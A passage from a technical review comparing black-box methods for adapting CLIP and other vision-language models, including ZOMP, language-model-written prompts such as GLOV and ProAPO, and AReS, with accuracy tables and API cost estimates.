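| UCF101 | 67.5% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 67.9% | 73.6% |
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 63.5% | 58.7% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 68.7% |
| Average | 57.3% | 56.2% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| Numbers searched | none | 37,600 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 417 | 11,556, then 46,224 |

ZOMP beats the zero-shot baseline on every dataset, while ZIP falls below it on four, including ImageNet. SVHN, EuroSAT and CLEVR contribute most of the gain, as they do for BlackVIP. On the other ten datasets, ZOMP gains 5.8 points on average and ZIP gains 1.4.

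The prompts also do reasonably well on datasets they weren't trained on. When Ghiasvand's team trained prompts on ImageNet and used them unchanged on the other 12 datasets, ZOMP averaged 56.9%, about the same as the 56.5% average for hand-written prompts.

### Are fewer dimensions the key?

ZOMP, in the last row of the table, searches up to 110 times as many numbers as ZIP and is six points more accurate, which doesn't fit the theory that smaller searches do better. ZOMP's ablations, again averaged over the 13 datasets, help explain this result.

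| What the search covers | Numbers | Plain SPSA | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 throughout | 11,556 | not tested | 67.3% |
| Rank 4 throughout | 46,224 | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| Rank 1, then rank 4 | 11,556, then 46,224 | 67.1% | 68.2% |
| Prompt vectors themselves | 46,080 | 65.6% | not tested |

Quadrupling the size of the search made no difference to accuracy. The gradient estimates had a lower relative error at rank 1, as the theory predicts, but this didn't lead to better prompts.

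The growing rank, ZOMP's main novelty, adds about a point with momentum and nothing without it. Even the gain with momentum is uncertain, because increasing the rank after 10% or 30% of the budget instead of 20% lowers the average to 67.8%, and the average with rank fixed at 4 has a standard deviation of one point across random seeds.

Factoring the prompts seems to matter more than the number of dimensions. With plain SPSA, the factored version scored 1.6 points higher than a direct search of almost the same size, though both can represent the same prompts. More than half of that gap comes from FGVCAircraft, where the direct search was very unstable.

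Most of ZOMP's lead over ZIP probably comes from where it puts the prompts. In tests by Ghiasvand's team on DTD, EuroSAT, OxfordPets and FVGCAircraft, a version of ZOMP with prompts only at the first layer of the text encoder averaged 58.5%, close to ZIP's 57.6% in the main table, although the settings differ slightly. Extending the prompts to nine layers of the text encoder raised the average to 60.7%, and adding the image encoder raised it to 62.9%. Together, these two changes increased the search from about 2,000 numbers to 46,000.

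The worst-case calculation counts noise in every dimension, but noise in a direction where the loss is flat does no harm. A more careful version replaces the number of dimensions, d, with the effective rank, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures divided by the largest one. If the loss curves equally in 250 directions and is flat in all the others, the effective rank is 250, whether the prompt has 5,000 numbers or 46,000. A five-direction step then gains about 1/50 as much as an exact one, compared with about 1/9,000 in the worst-case calculation for the larger prompt.

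*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) cites several proofs along these lines, as well as proofs that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable without extra assumptions. But *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) points out that finding the effective rank takes a lot of computation, so it is little help in choosing a method. Still, the idea would explain how the experiments in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) could tune all the parameters of language models that have billions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes similar evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement when such models learn a new task.

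A low intrinsic dimension doesn't justify searching in a random subspace. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, studied soft prompts for RoBERTa-Large, a language model. They computed gradients at 5,000 random prompts and estimated that these gradients vary in at most about 250 dimensions, however long the prompt is. Yet on each of seven tasks, CMA-ES ended with a higher training loss in a random 500-dimensional subspace than when it searched over all 5,120 numbers in the prompt (0.031 versus 0.007 on one task). The useful directions may be few at any one prompt but differ between prompts, so that no fixed subspace contains them all.

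But a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a better classifier. In a later test, searching the full space matched the subspace method on most training losses but did worse on test data until Cai and colleagues added a penalty against overfitting. With 16 examples per class, a small search space limits how much noise a prompt can fit. Park's team also credits ZIP's few parameters with reducing overfitting, which is a better reason to use few parameters than the difficulty of searching over many.

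The evidence suggests that dimension is not the main obstacle for CLIP, at least up to 46,000 numbers. Park's test with 64 vectors shows that adding numbers can hurt, but it added them all at the text encoder's input, where a few vectors may already achieve most of what a prompt can.

### What 5,000 queries cost

Park's team state their budget as 5,000 API calls, which understates the computation because each call computes the loss on a batch of images. With 128 images per batch, 5,000 calls come to 640,000 image evaluations. On EuroSAT, that means running each of the 160 training images through the model 4,000 times.

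At Google's standard price for embedding an image, 640,000 evaluations would cost about $77 per dataset. That is much less than BlackVIP, whose 12 million calls on EuroSAT would cost about $1,400, but much more than LFA, which costs about $10 on ImageNet and reaches a higher accuracy. Encoding the text adds to this cost, since 5,000 queries on ImageNet require the text encoder to process five million class prompts.

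Researchers also count queries differently. In CraFT, a query scores one candidate on the whole training set, which takes 125 batches of 128 images on 16-shot ImageNet. ZOMP counts each batch as a query, so CraFT's budget of 8,000 queries would be a million by ZOMP's count.

BPT-VLM's results in these comparisons depend on how queries are counted. Ghiasvand and colleagues count one query for every batch used to score a candidate. In one of their tests, with 4,096 training images, scoring a candidate took 32 queries, so the budget covered only 156 candidates, or about five generations of 30. CMA-ES can't learn much about the shape of the loss in five generations. This way of counting is fair to a customer who pays by the image, but the results mainly show that BPT-VLM is a poor choice on a small query budget.

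None of these budgets includes the search for good settings. Ghiasvand's team made 204 shorter development runs across all the methods in their later experiments, and a customer would also have to pay for some runs like these.

### Vectors that no service accepts

A more serious objection is that ordinary services don't accept prompt vectors. All three methods need a gray-box service that does, and ZOMP needs one that accepts them at nine layers inside each encoder. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger interface than one that takes only pixels and text, and they exclude commercial services from their claims. Park and colleagues call their setting "purely black-box", but they concede in an appendix that models such as ChatGPT and Gemini don't support it. They hope future services will.

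Park's team also argue that ZIP is safer for the model's owner than LFA or CraFT because it needs only the loss, while those methods need scores for each class, which could reveal sensitive information. That protection is weak, because the loss for a single image reveals the probability of whichever label the user supplies. A user who submits the same image once with each possible label can recover every probability. Even if the owner required large batches, a user could fill a batch with copies of one image.

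If the service returns embeddings, as Ghiasvand's team allow, there is little reason to search for prompts. With the same encoder and number of images, LFA beats ZOMP on all six datasets for which this report has results for both.

| Dataset | ZOMP | LFA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Caltech101 | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Food101 | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| EuroSAT | 80.4% | 87.3% |
| DTD | 56.4% | 72.7% |
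| FGVCAircraft | 28.2% | 45.1% |

### Saving memory

Avoiding gradients also saves memory, even for someone who has the weights. Backpropagation has to store the layers' activations, while a method that only runs the model forwards can discard them immediately.

Ghiasvand's team measured the memory saving on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, where the task is to find the right caption for a photograph and vice versa. With batches of 128, ZOMP's memory use peaked at 1.31 GiB. Training the same prompts with exact gradients and AdamW, a variant of Adam, peaked at 15.52 GiB, nearly 12 times as much.

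The saving reduces accuracy. The top result was correct in 42.8% of searches with unadapted CLIP, 46.4% with ZOMP and 51.5% with AdamW, so ZOMP achieved about two-fifths of AdamW's gain. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, ZOMP nearly matched AdamW on OxfordPets, at 94.6% against 94.9%, but reached only 59.6% against 73.8% on DTD.

ZOMP doesn't save computation either. Training with AdamW took 20 epochs on 4,096 COCO images, which is about 82,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the total is less than half that of ZOMP's 640,000 forward passes.

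A user who is short of memory could instead use activation checkpointing, which stores only some layers' activations and recomputes the rest during backpropagation. According to *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), it typically reduces the number of stored layers from L to about √L. For CLIP's 12 layers, that could reduce the AdamW run's 15.5 GiB to perhaps 5 or 6 GiB, if that run stored all activations. The gradients would stay exact, and each step would need about one extra forward pass.

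*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), which introduced a forward-only method called MeZO, argues that checkpointing needs more computation than MeZO when it uses as little memory. But that comparison covers only a single step, and a step along an exact gradient makes far more progress than one along a noisy estimate.

The 15.5 GiB needed for a model as small as CLIP fits on one good graphics card, and classifiers trained on stored embeddings avoid backpropagation through the encoders. Forward-only tuning makes more sense for models so large that backpropagation won't fit on the user's hardware, but Ghiasvand's team has not yet tested ZOMP on a model that large.

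## Letting a language model write the prompts

A text prompt works with any service that accepts text, unlike the prompt vectors that ZIP and ZOMP search for. Most random strings of words make useless prompts, but a language model narrows the search because almost everything it writes is a plausible sentence. It can describe each class once, or keep rewriting a template while the user reports which versions classify best. Rewriting can work even when the service returns only labels.

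### Descriptions written once

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which visual features distinguish each class in a photograph. Their method, known as DCLIP, attaches each feature to the class name, as in "hen, which has red, brown or white feathers". It then scores class c for image x by averaging over the class's set of descriptions D(c):

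s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x)

Here φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between description d and image x. A user can see which descriptions matched and edit the bad ones. For example, GPT-3 mostly described grooms as wearing tuxedos, and adding other clothing, such as kimonos, to the descriptions helped CLIP recognise weddings from other cultures.

With ViT-B/16, DCLIP reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 64.1% for bare class names, which are a weak baseline. With the larger ViT-L/14, DCLIP reached 75.0%, compared with 75.5% with OpenAI's hand-written prompts.

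*What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) got better results with whole sentences. Its method, CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models), asks GPT-3 several questions about each class, samples ten answers to each, and averages the text embeddings of the answers. With ViT-L/14, CuPL averaged 74.8% over 15 datasets, compared with 73.4% for hand-written prompts. The largest gain was 6.5 points on DTD, the texture dataset. People still had to write the questions, but 45 different questions replaced 175 templates.

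GPT-3 writes descriptions from the class name alone, without the images, so some are useless or wrong. Menon and Vondrick found that it described the taste and smell of jackfruit. For the scooter class "Vespa" it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. In *ProAPO*, Qu, Gou and colleagues (2025) found "feet" listed for the dish Peking duck, and the same "hooked bill" and "webbed feet" for two species of albatross. The albatross descriptions are correct but don't distinguish the two species.

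Using a stronger language model to write the descriptions doesn't improve accuracy much. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) reports 67.9% accuracy with descriptions from GPT-3.5 and 68.4% with descriptions from GPT-4o.

CLIP may not make much use of the descriptions' content. In a comparison by Qu and colleagues with ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets, DCLIP averaged 60.0%, while Waffle, which attaches random words to the class names, averaged 60.9%. Part of the benefit of descriptions probably comes from averaging many texts, regardless of their content. CuPL averaged 62.3% in the same comparison, which suggests that good sentences do help. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) also points to problems in how CLIP handles fine-grained descriptions.

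DCLIP and CuPL need no labelled images. But they average over several texts per class, so they need a similarity or an embedding for every text, which a service that returns only a label doesn't provide.

### Showing ChatGPT what worked

Liu and colleagues search for one template to use for every class in a dataset. The search needs only the template's accuracy on the labelled images, which a user can calculate from labels alone.

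Liu's team made about two million templates from a million web image captions by replacing noun phrases with a blank for the class name. Their program draws 100 of these templates at random and measures how many training images CLIP classifies correctly with each. It sends ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the 15 best and the 15 worst, and asks it to identify what separates them and write a better template of fewer than 15 words. The program scores the new template, adds it to the pool and sends ChatGPT the updated lists.

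After ten such steps, the program restarts from the same 100 templates, because ChatGPT's answers vary. It does this 50 times, then draws a fresh 100 templates, and repeats the whole process 20 times. It returns the template with the highest training accuracy.

ChatGPT receives no images or class names. In the default version it doesn't receive the accuracies either, only the two lists of good and bad templates. Liu's team compare the difference between the good and bad templates to a gradient because it hints at a direction in which to move.

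Their control experiments, with one training image per class and the ResNet-50 encoder, show how much this hint helps. The best of the randomly drawn templates averaged 56.0% over 11 datasets. Asking ChatGPT only to paraphrase good templates raised this to 59.0%. Showing it the 30 best templates gave 60.1%, and showing it 15 good and 15 bad ones gave 61.1%. So about three of the five points come from testing many sensible variations, and about two come from the feedback. GPT-4 reached 60.9%, no better than GPT-3.5.

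Many short conversations with ChatGPT worked better than a few long ones, because it tends to keep producing variations of one idea. With 500 requests per draw, 50 attempts of ten steps each worked best, while five attempts of 100 steps each scored 1.3 points lower on ImageNet.

### What 10,000 templates cost

Each dataset takes 20 draws × 50 attempts × 10 steps = 10,000 requests to ChatGPT. At about 500 tokens per request, that is five million tokens, which cost $7.50 when Liu's team ran the experiments. They put the total cost at around $100 for all 11 datasets. The same five million tokens would cost about 50 cents as input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

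Scoring the templates takes far more computation, because the program has to try each one on every training image. A user who can store embeddings avoids most of this. An image's embedding doesn't depend on the template, so one call per image is enough for the whole search. Each new template then requires only one new text embedding per class and some dot products on the user's own machine. A service that returns only labels doesn't return the embeddings it computes, so the user has to send every image again with each template.

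The table compares the two cases for 10,000 templates. The 2,000 randomly drawn templates would add a fifth to the larger numbers.

| Training set | Labels only: images sent | Stored embeddings: images sent | Stored embeddings: class sentences sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, 1-shot | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| EuroSAT, 16-shot | 1.6 million | 160 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet, 1-shot | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 million |
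| ImageNet, 16-shot | 160 million | 16,000 | 10 million |

At Google's standard price for embedding an image, 160 million images would cost about $19,000. With stored embeddings, the images would cost $2 and the class sentences about $40, assuming 20 tokens per sentence. But a user who can get embeddings has better methods, such as training a linear classifier on them. The search is therefore most expensive for users who can't get embeddings, and they are the only ones who really need it.

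Scoring templates by their accuracy on a few labeled images is also coarse. 1-shot EuroSAT has only 10 labeled images, one per class, so each of the 10,000 templates gets one of 11 possible scores. Many will tie for first place, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Results with one image per class

Liu's team ran their main comparison with ResNet-50 and one training image per class. The averages cover the usual 11 datasets.

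| Method | What the user needs from the model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | labels | 54.0% |
| "a photo of a {class}" | labels | 55.6% |
| BlackVIP | probabilities | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's hand-written templates | labels | 58.8% |
| CoOp | weights | 59.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | labels | 61.1% |
| Cross-Modal Adaptation | embeddings | 64.7% |

Liu and colleagues count Cross-Modal Adaptation as a white-box method, the best of those they compare, although it needs only embeddings.

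Liu's team beat CoOp by 1.5 points even without access to the weights, but about half of that lead comes from FGVCAircraft, where CoOp fell to 9.6%. CoOp did better on EuroSAT, Flowers102 and UCF101. The team attribute their lead to overfitting by CoOp, because a learned vector can fit the incidental details of a single photograph more easily than a short English sentence can.

The lead over the hand-written templates is also uneven. EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 37.6% to 49.0%, accounts for nearly half of it, and the other ten datasets gain 1.4 points on average. On ImageNet, the new template reached 59.6%. *CARPRT* (2026), a paper on weighting prompts, reports 59.7% with the same encoder for the 80 hand-written templates that OpenAI, CLIP's developer, recommends. One good template therefore seems to work about as well as 80 ordinary ones averaged together.

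More labelled images hardly help the search. With 16 per class, it averaged 61.4%, a gain of 0.3 points, while CoOp rose to 73.4%. A template of fewer than 15 words that applies to every class can't hold much of what could be learned from 16 images per class.

### Readable templates and their transfer to other models

The winning templates are readable by humans. The one for Food101 mentions "diverse cuisine and ingredients", and the one for EuroSAT begins with "A top-down view". ChatGPT produced these phrases without being told what the pictures showed, presumably because the better templates in its lists already tended toward similar wording.

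A readable template doesn't always make sense. The StanfordCars template describes a car "featuring a wide range of color options for easy selection", which reads like advertising and describes nothing visible in a photograph of one car. A person can check such a template for offensive or misleading words, but can't tell from reading it why it works.

Text prompts have a clearer advantage when they are reused with a different model. Liu's team optimised prompts for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on ImageNet, using 16 images per class, then used them unchanged with three other versions of CLIP.

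| Prompt | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a {class}" | 57.9% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| CoOp's learned vectors | 63.0% | 20.6% | 31.7% | 39.5% |
| Liu's template | 59.9% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 67.0% |

CoOp's vectors fail on other versions of CLIP because OpenAI trained each version separately, with its own text encoder. A vector that works like a useful word in one encoder may be meaningless in another. Prompts written in words avoid this problem because each encoder converts the words into its own vectors.

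The template beats "a photo of a {class}" by 2.0 points on the encoder it was made for, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on the others. A search run directly on ViT-B/16, with one image per class, reached 67.8%. If a supplier replaces the model without notice, a customer's optimised template will probably do no harm, but the search is worth repeating.

### A re-test that isn't one

The AReS paper by Zhang and colleagues reports much worse results for Liu's method. Its table for ViT-B/16 with 16 images per class lists the method at 54.5% over ten datasets, below zero-shot CLIP's 57.2%, and reports about five billion calls.

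Zhang's team used a stronger encoder, GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, and a different mix of datasets, any of which could help explain the different results. Template search does gain less with a better encoder. In Liu's ImageNet tests, the method's lead over the hand-written template was 1.4 points with ResNet-50 and 1.1 with ViT-B/16. But that is still a gain, whereas in the AReS table the method loses seven points on UCF101 and nine on StanfordCars.

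A simpler explanation is that the AReS figures come from another run that Liu's team published, which used GPT-4, ResNet-50 and one image per class. The figures are identical to that run's results on all eight datasets that the two papers share.

| Dataset | Liu's GPT-4 run, ResNet-50, 1-shot | Liu's method in the AReS table | Hand-written, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 71.3% |
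| DTD | 45.0% | 45.0% | 42.3% | 43.9% |
| UCF101 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| Food101 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| EuroSAT | 48.0% | 48.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| OxfordPets | 87.7% | 87.7% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| StanfordCars | 56.2% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| SUN397 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 62.6% |
| Average | 62.9% | 62.9% | 60.6% | 66.6% |

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly took these eight numbers from the earlier paper and compared them with a stronger encoder's baseline, because a new experiment with a different encoder and 16 times as many images would not reproduce them to the tenth of a point. Against the right baseline, the method gains 2.3 points on these eight datasets instead of losing 3.7. In the AReS table, the method scores slightly above zero-shot CLIP on the two datasets that Liu's team never tested.

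The five billion calls look overstated too. The ten training sets contain 16,704 images, so scoring 10,000 templates takes 167 million calls. The published total, 5,011 million, is 30 times that number plus one pass over the test images. Zhang's team seems to have counted all 30 templates that ChatGPT sees at each step, although the program has already scored those and only needs to score the new one. Even counting the 2,000 starting templates, the total would be about 200 million, well below BlackVIP's 754 million. The accuracy figures come from runs with one image per class, which would take about 12.5 million calls.

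Mirza, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide a more useful check in *GLOV*. They ran Liu's method with ViT-B/32 and one image per class on 16 datasets, five of them ImageNet or its variants. Its mean accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 56.0% for "a photo of a {class}" and 57.9% for OpenAI's hand-written prompts averaged together. On OxfordPets it scored three points below the plain template. The method therefore seems to help, but less than the original paper suggests, and a user whose service allows averaging across prompts could do as well with OpenAI's published list.

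### ProAPO: editing descriptions instead of rewriting them

Liu's template has to suit every class, so it can't mention the white body that distinguishes one albatross species from another. ProAPO (Progressively Automatic Prompt Optimization) also searches over descriptions of individual classes. This greatly increases the number of possible prompts, and asking a language model for each new candidate would be slow and expensive, so Qu and colleagues ask it for one batch of text at the start and only rearrange that text afterwards.

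The search first looks for a good set of templates, beginning with "a photo of a {class}." and drawing on OpenAI's list of 80. It then turns to descriptions, drawing on CuPL's sentences and on synonyms for the class names. Five operations produce new candidates in both stages:

- add a text from the library to the current set
- remove a text from the set
- replace one text with another from the library
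- crossover, which merges two high-scoring sets
- mutation, which fills a set of the same size with random picks from the merged set and the library

The program scores the candidates on the labelled images, keeps the best few and repeats this for four rounds.

With one image per class, many candidates tie on training accuracy. In one example from Qu's team, the tied candidates scored anywhere from 63.6% to 64.3% on the test images. ProAPO breaks such ties by also rewarding confidence in the right answer:

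F = accuracy + α × mean of log s(x, y)

where s(x, y) is the score that image x gets for its correct class y. Qu's team call the second term an entropy constraint, but it is closer to the usual loss with its sign reversed. They set α to 1,000. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as their formula implies, then a rise of 0.001 in the average logarithm counts as much as going from no correct answers to all correct. In practice, the search probably spends most of its effort lowering a loss much like CoOp's, but over sentences instead of vectors.

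ProAPO optimises descriptions only for the classes with the lowest accuracy, those that gained most from descriptions, and the classes CLIP confuses with either group. Compared with optimising the descriptions of every class, this cut the running time from 306 minutes to 15 and lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points.

With ResNet-50 and one image per class, ProAPO averaged 64.6% over the 11 datasets, 3.5 points more than Liu's method and level with Cross-Modal Adaptation. With ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets, it raised CuPL's average from 62.3% to 65.0%. Starting from DCLIP's descriptions instead, it raised the average from 60.0% to 63.3%. EuroSAT accounts for about a third of the gain over CuPL. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only 0.3 points, perhaps because CuPL's sentences already separate most of its classes.

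The earlier *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) also evolved class descriptions, but according to Qu's team it scored them on the whole labelled validation set.

ProAPO's prompts, optimised on ImageNet with ResNet-50, scored 64.6% when used with ViT-B/32, compared with 62.2% for Liu's template. But CuPL's sentences get 64.4% on that encoder without optimisation, so nearly all of the improvement that transfers was already in the library before optimisation.

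ProAPO's advantage over Liu's method requires more access to the model. Both the second term of its score and the averaging over several texts require a number for each text, so the service has to return similarities, probabilities or embeddings. Averaging matters a good deal, since Qu's team found that a set of templates chosen on the training images beat even the best single template chosen on the test images.

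### GLOV: steering the language model from inside

GLOV keeps Liu's idea of rewriting templates after feedback, but gives the language model more information. It describes the task and shows the five best and five worst templates found so far, with their accuracies. The model writes ten new templates in each of 100 rounds, or 1,000 in total, a tenth of Liu's number.

Mirza and colleagues also change the language model's internal state while it writes. They run the best template so far through the model and average its internal vectors at a middle layer over all the tokens, which gives H₊. The second-best template gives H₋ in the same way. For each new token, they then shift the model's vector h at that layer:

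h ← h + α(H₊ − H₋)

The difference should point from a good style of prompt towards a slightly better one. The program chooses the strength α by trying several values on the training images.

This steering requires the weights of the language model, so GLOV uses Llama 3, an open model, and couldn't use ChatGPT. Steering needs nothing more from CLIP, since the search still relies only on accuracy. The final classifier does need scores or embeddings, because it averages the three best templates. A user who gets only labels could instead take a majority vote among the three, which requires three calls per image, but Mirza's team didn't report testing this.

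The table gives averages over the 16 datasets with one training image per class. LLaVA-OneVision is an open chat model that reads images and writes text.

| Prompt | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 56.0% | 33.9% |
| Liu's search | 57.1% | not tested |
| OpenAI's hand-written prompts | 57.9% | not applicable |
| GLOV without steering | 58.3% | 53.0% |
| GLOV | 59.6% | 55.5% |

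Steering adds 1.3 points on CLIP. GLOV outperforms Liu's method partly because it averages three templates rather than using one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead is due to better search. Replacing the small Llama model with one of 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points on all five datasets that Mirza's team tried, whereas a larger model didn't improve results in Liu's test with GPT-4.

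The templates found with ViT-B/32 also raised the 16-dataset average for other encoders, from 61.8% to 63.9% with ViT-B/16 and from 70.5% to 72.7% with ViT-L/14.

*UNBOX* (2026) uses language-model agents to explain what a closed image classifier responds to, rather than to adapt it. One agent suggests changes to a prompt based only on a loss value, and another writes the new version in at most 20 words. *CARPRT* (2026) gives existing prompts different weights for different classes instead of searching for new prompts, and it uses no labelled images.

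### Models that answer in words

A chat model that reads images replies in free text, so the user has to match its replies to the class names. GLOV does this using only the replies and a separate text model that runs on the user's machine. The text model embeds the reply and each class name, and GLOV predicts the class whose name is most similar to the reply.

GLOV raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 21.6 points on average and by 57.5 points on StanfordCars, from 21.7% to 79.2%. Most of these gains probably come from a poor starting prompt, which asked the model to describe and name "the category present in this image". "Car" is a reasonable answer to that prompt, but it doesn't distinguish between the 196 car models in the dataset. The best prompt from the unsteered search reached 73.9% by asking for the make and model, a question that anyone who knew the task could have written without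 a search.

A multiple-choice test supports this interpretation. When the question listed four possible answers, which showed how specific the answer should be, GLOV's prompts gained only 2.8 points on flowers, 4.1 on aircraft, 1.5 on food and 1.4 on pets.

Searching for a chat model's prompt can be cheap, though. For LLaVA-OneVision, Mirza's team tried 125 prompts, five in each of 25 rounds. On ImageNet, they got 49.9% when they scored the prompts on 50 labelled images from 50 classes, compared with 51.7% when they used 1,000 images and 36.5% with the starting prompt. Scoring 125 prompts on 50 images takes 6,250 calls, plus any needed to choose α. Zhang and colleagues paid $14.60 to classify 8,100 images with GPT-4o, and at that rate 6,250 calls would cost about $11.

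The same search can find instructions that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. Mirza's team optimised a safety instruction on 50 examples and put it in front of every request. On a benchmark of harmful requests paired with harmless images, LLaVA-OneVision's rate of harmful answers fell from 61.8% to 1.1%. The same instruction lowered the rate for another open model, Molmo, from 28.3% to 6.6%, though Molmo did slightly worse on harmless requests.

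LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo are open models, like the CLIP encoders in the other tests, but Liu and colleagues also tested a closed one, the image generator DALL-E 3. They had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, compare each generated picture with the user's request and rewrite the prompt, repeating this three times. Two volunteers rated how well the pictures matched the requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.62 to 3.56. When two designers revised prompts by hand, it rose from 2.28 to 2.86. The evidence is weak because there were only two raters, but the method ran on a commercial product through its ordinary text interface.

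## Using a local open model in place of the missing gradients: AReS and BETA

A user who can't compute gradients through a closed model can still compute them through an open one. AReS and BETA, both from April 2026 and led by Yunbei Zhang of Tulane University, run an open model on the user's own machine and learn a visual prompt by backpropagation through it. They are black-box methods because the closed model's service only has to take images and return probabilities. AReS learns from labelled images, sends each one to the service once, and doesn't use the service after that. BETA works without labels and calls the service for every image it classifies.

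### How AReS works

AReS (Alternative efficient Reprogramming approach for Service models) begins with a stage that Zhang and colleagues call priming. The user sends each training image to the service once and stores the probabilities that come back. The user then puts a linear layer on top of a frozen local encoder and trains the layer to reproduce those probabilities by minimising

−Σⱼ p_S,j log p_L,j

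where p_S,j is the service's probability for class j and p_L,j is the local model's. This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the service's probabilities in place of the true label. Priming therefore needs no labels, and extra unlabelled images improve the final result. It does assume that the service's terms let customers train a model on its answers.

The second stage uses the true labels. The linear layer stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts a frame around the image to lower the classification loss. The local model then classifies new images with this frame added, at no charge.

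Priming also works with a service that has a fixed list of labels. If the service can return only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the linear layer learns to predict those classes for photographs of, say, flowers. A table of conditional probabilities then maps the ImageNet classes to flower names.

Zhang's team support the method with a theorem. Let R_S and R_L be the average losses of the service and the local model after each has received its own best frame. Then

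R_L − ε ≤ R_S ≤ R_L

so a well-primed local model is nearly as good as the service could be. But the proof assumes that the two models' raw scores differ by at most ε on average even after both have their frames, which is most of what needed proving. It also assumes that the service never has the higher loss. That sits badly with the team's own results on SVHN, where AReS reached 63.2% and a frame trained on CLIP with exact gradients reached 60.2%. The case for AReS rests on its experiments.

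### Ten datasets, two of them failures

The main test used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder as the service, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet as the local encoder, and 16 images per class. The middle column below shows results for the same kind of frame on the local model without CLIP, using the model's ImageNet classes and a translation table.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Local frame, no service | AReS |
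|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 17.9% | 28.4% | 63.2% |
| EuroSAT | 47.9% | 70.6% | 85.7% |
| German traffic signs | 21.0% | 17.4% | 39.4% |
| Flowers102 | 71.3% | 55.0% | 86.6% |
| DTD | 43.9% | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| UCF101 | 66.9% | 42.0% | 67.1% |
| SUN397 | 62.6% | 29.6% | 62.8% |
| OxfordPets | 89.1% | 70.7% | 88.9% |
| Food101 | 85.9% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| StanfordCars | 65.2% | 5.7% | 43.2% |
| Average | 57.2% | 38.2% | 65.4% |

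AReS beat BlackVIP's average of 62.9% with about 17,000 calls instead of 754 million, and it trained in under four hours instead of 198. But SVHN and EuroSAT account for slightly more than the whole average gain over zero-shot CLIP. On the other eight datasets, losses on food and cars offset the improvements on flowers and traffic signs, so AReS averages about the same as zero-shot CLIP.

On Food101 and StanfordCars, even a frame trained on CLIP itself with exact gradients lowers accuracy or barely raises it. This explains why AReS can't improve on zero-shot CLIP there, but not why it loses 17 and 22 points. Most of that loss must come from swapping CLIP for a local copy. ImageNet has few dishes and only broad types of car, and a linear layer trained on 16 answers per class can't learn distinctions that the frozen encoder doesn't make.

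A variant called AReS-MS (for model selection) compares the two models after priming and returns to the unadapted service when the local model's accuracy is too far below the service's. It uses the service for food and cars, which raises the average to 69.3%, but the user must again pay the service for each of those images. A reliable comparison also requires some labelled images that the local model hasn't trained on, since its accuracy on its training images would be misleadingly high.

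If the service returns embeddings, it is hard to recommend AReS for its accuracy. With the same CLIP encoder and number of images, LFA reached 72.7% on DTD and 87.5% on Food101. However, LFA needs another call to the service for every new image.

### What the trials on paid services cost

The AReS paper also compares the methods on EuroSAT with three other models: LLaVA, an open chat model that reads images; OpenAI's GPT-4o; and Clarifai's image-recognition service. Clarifai has no zero-shot figure because users can't give it new class names. The costs cover training and the classification of 8,100 test images.

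| Method | LLaVA | GPT-4o | Cost | Clarifai | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.1% | 59.4% | $14.60 | n/a | n/a |
| BAR | 34.1% | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 39.4% | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 73.1% | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

AReS needs 160 API calls in total, one per training image, so it is the clear choice for a customer with about $100 to spend.

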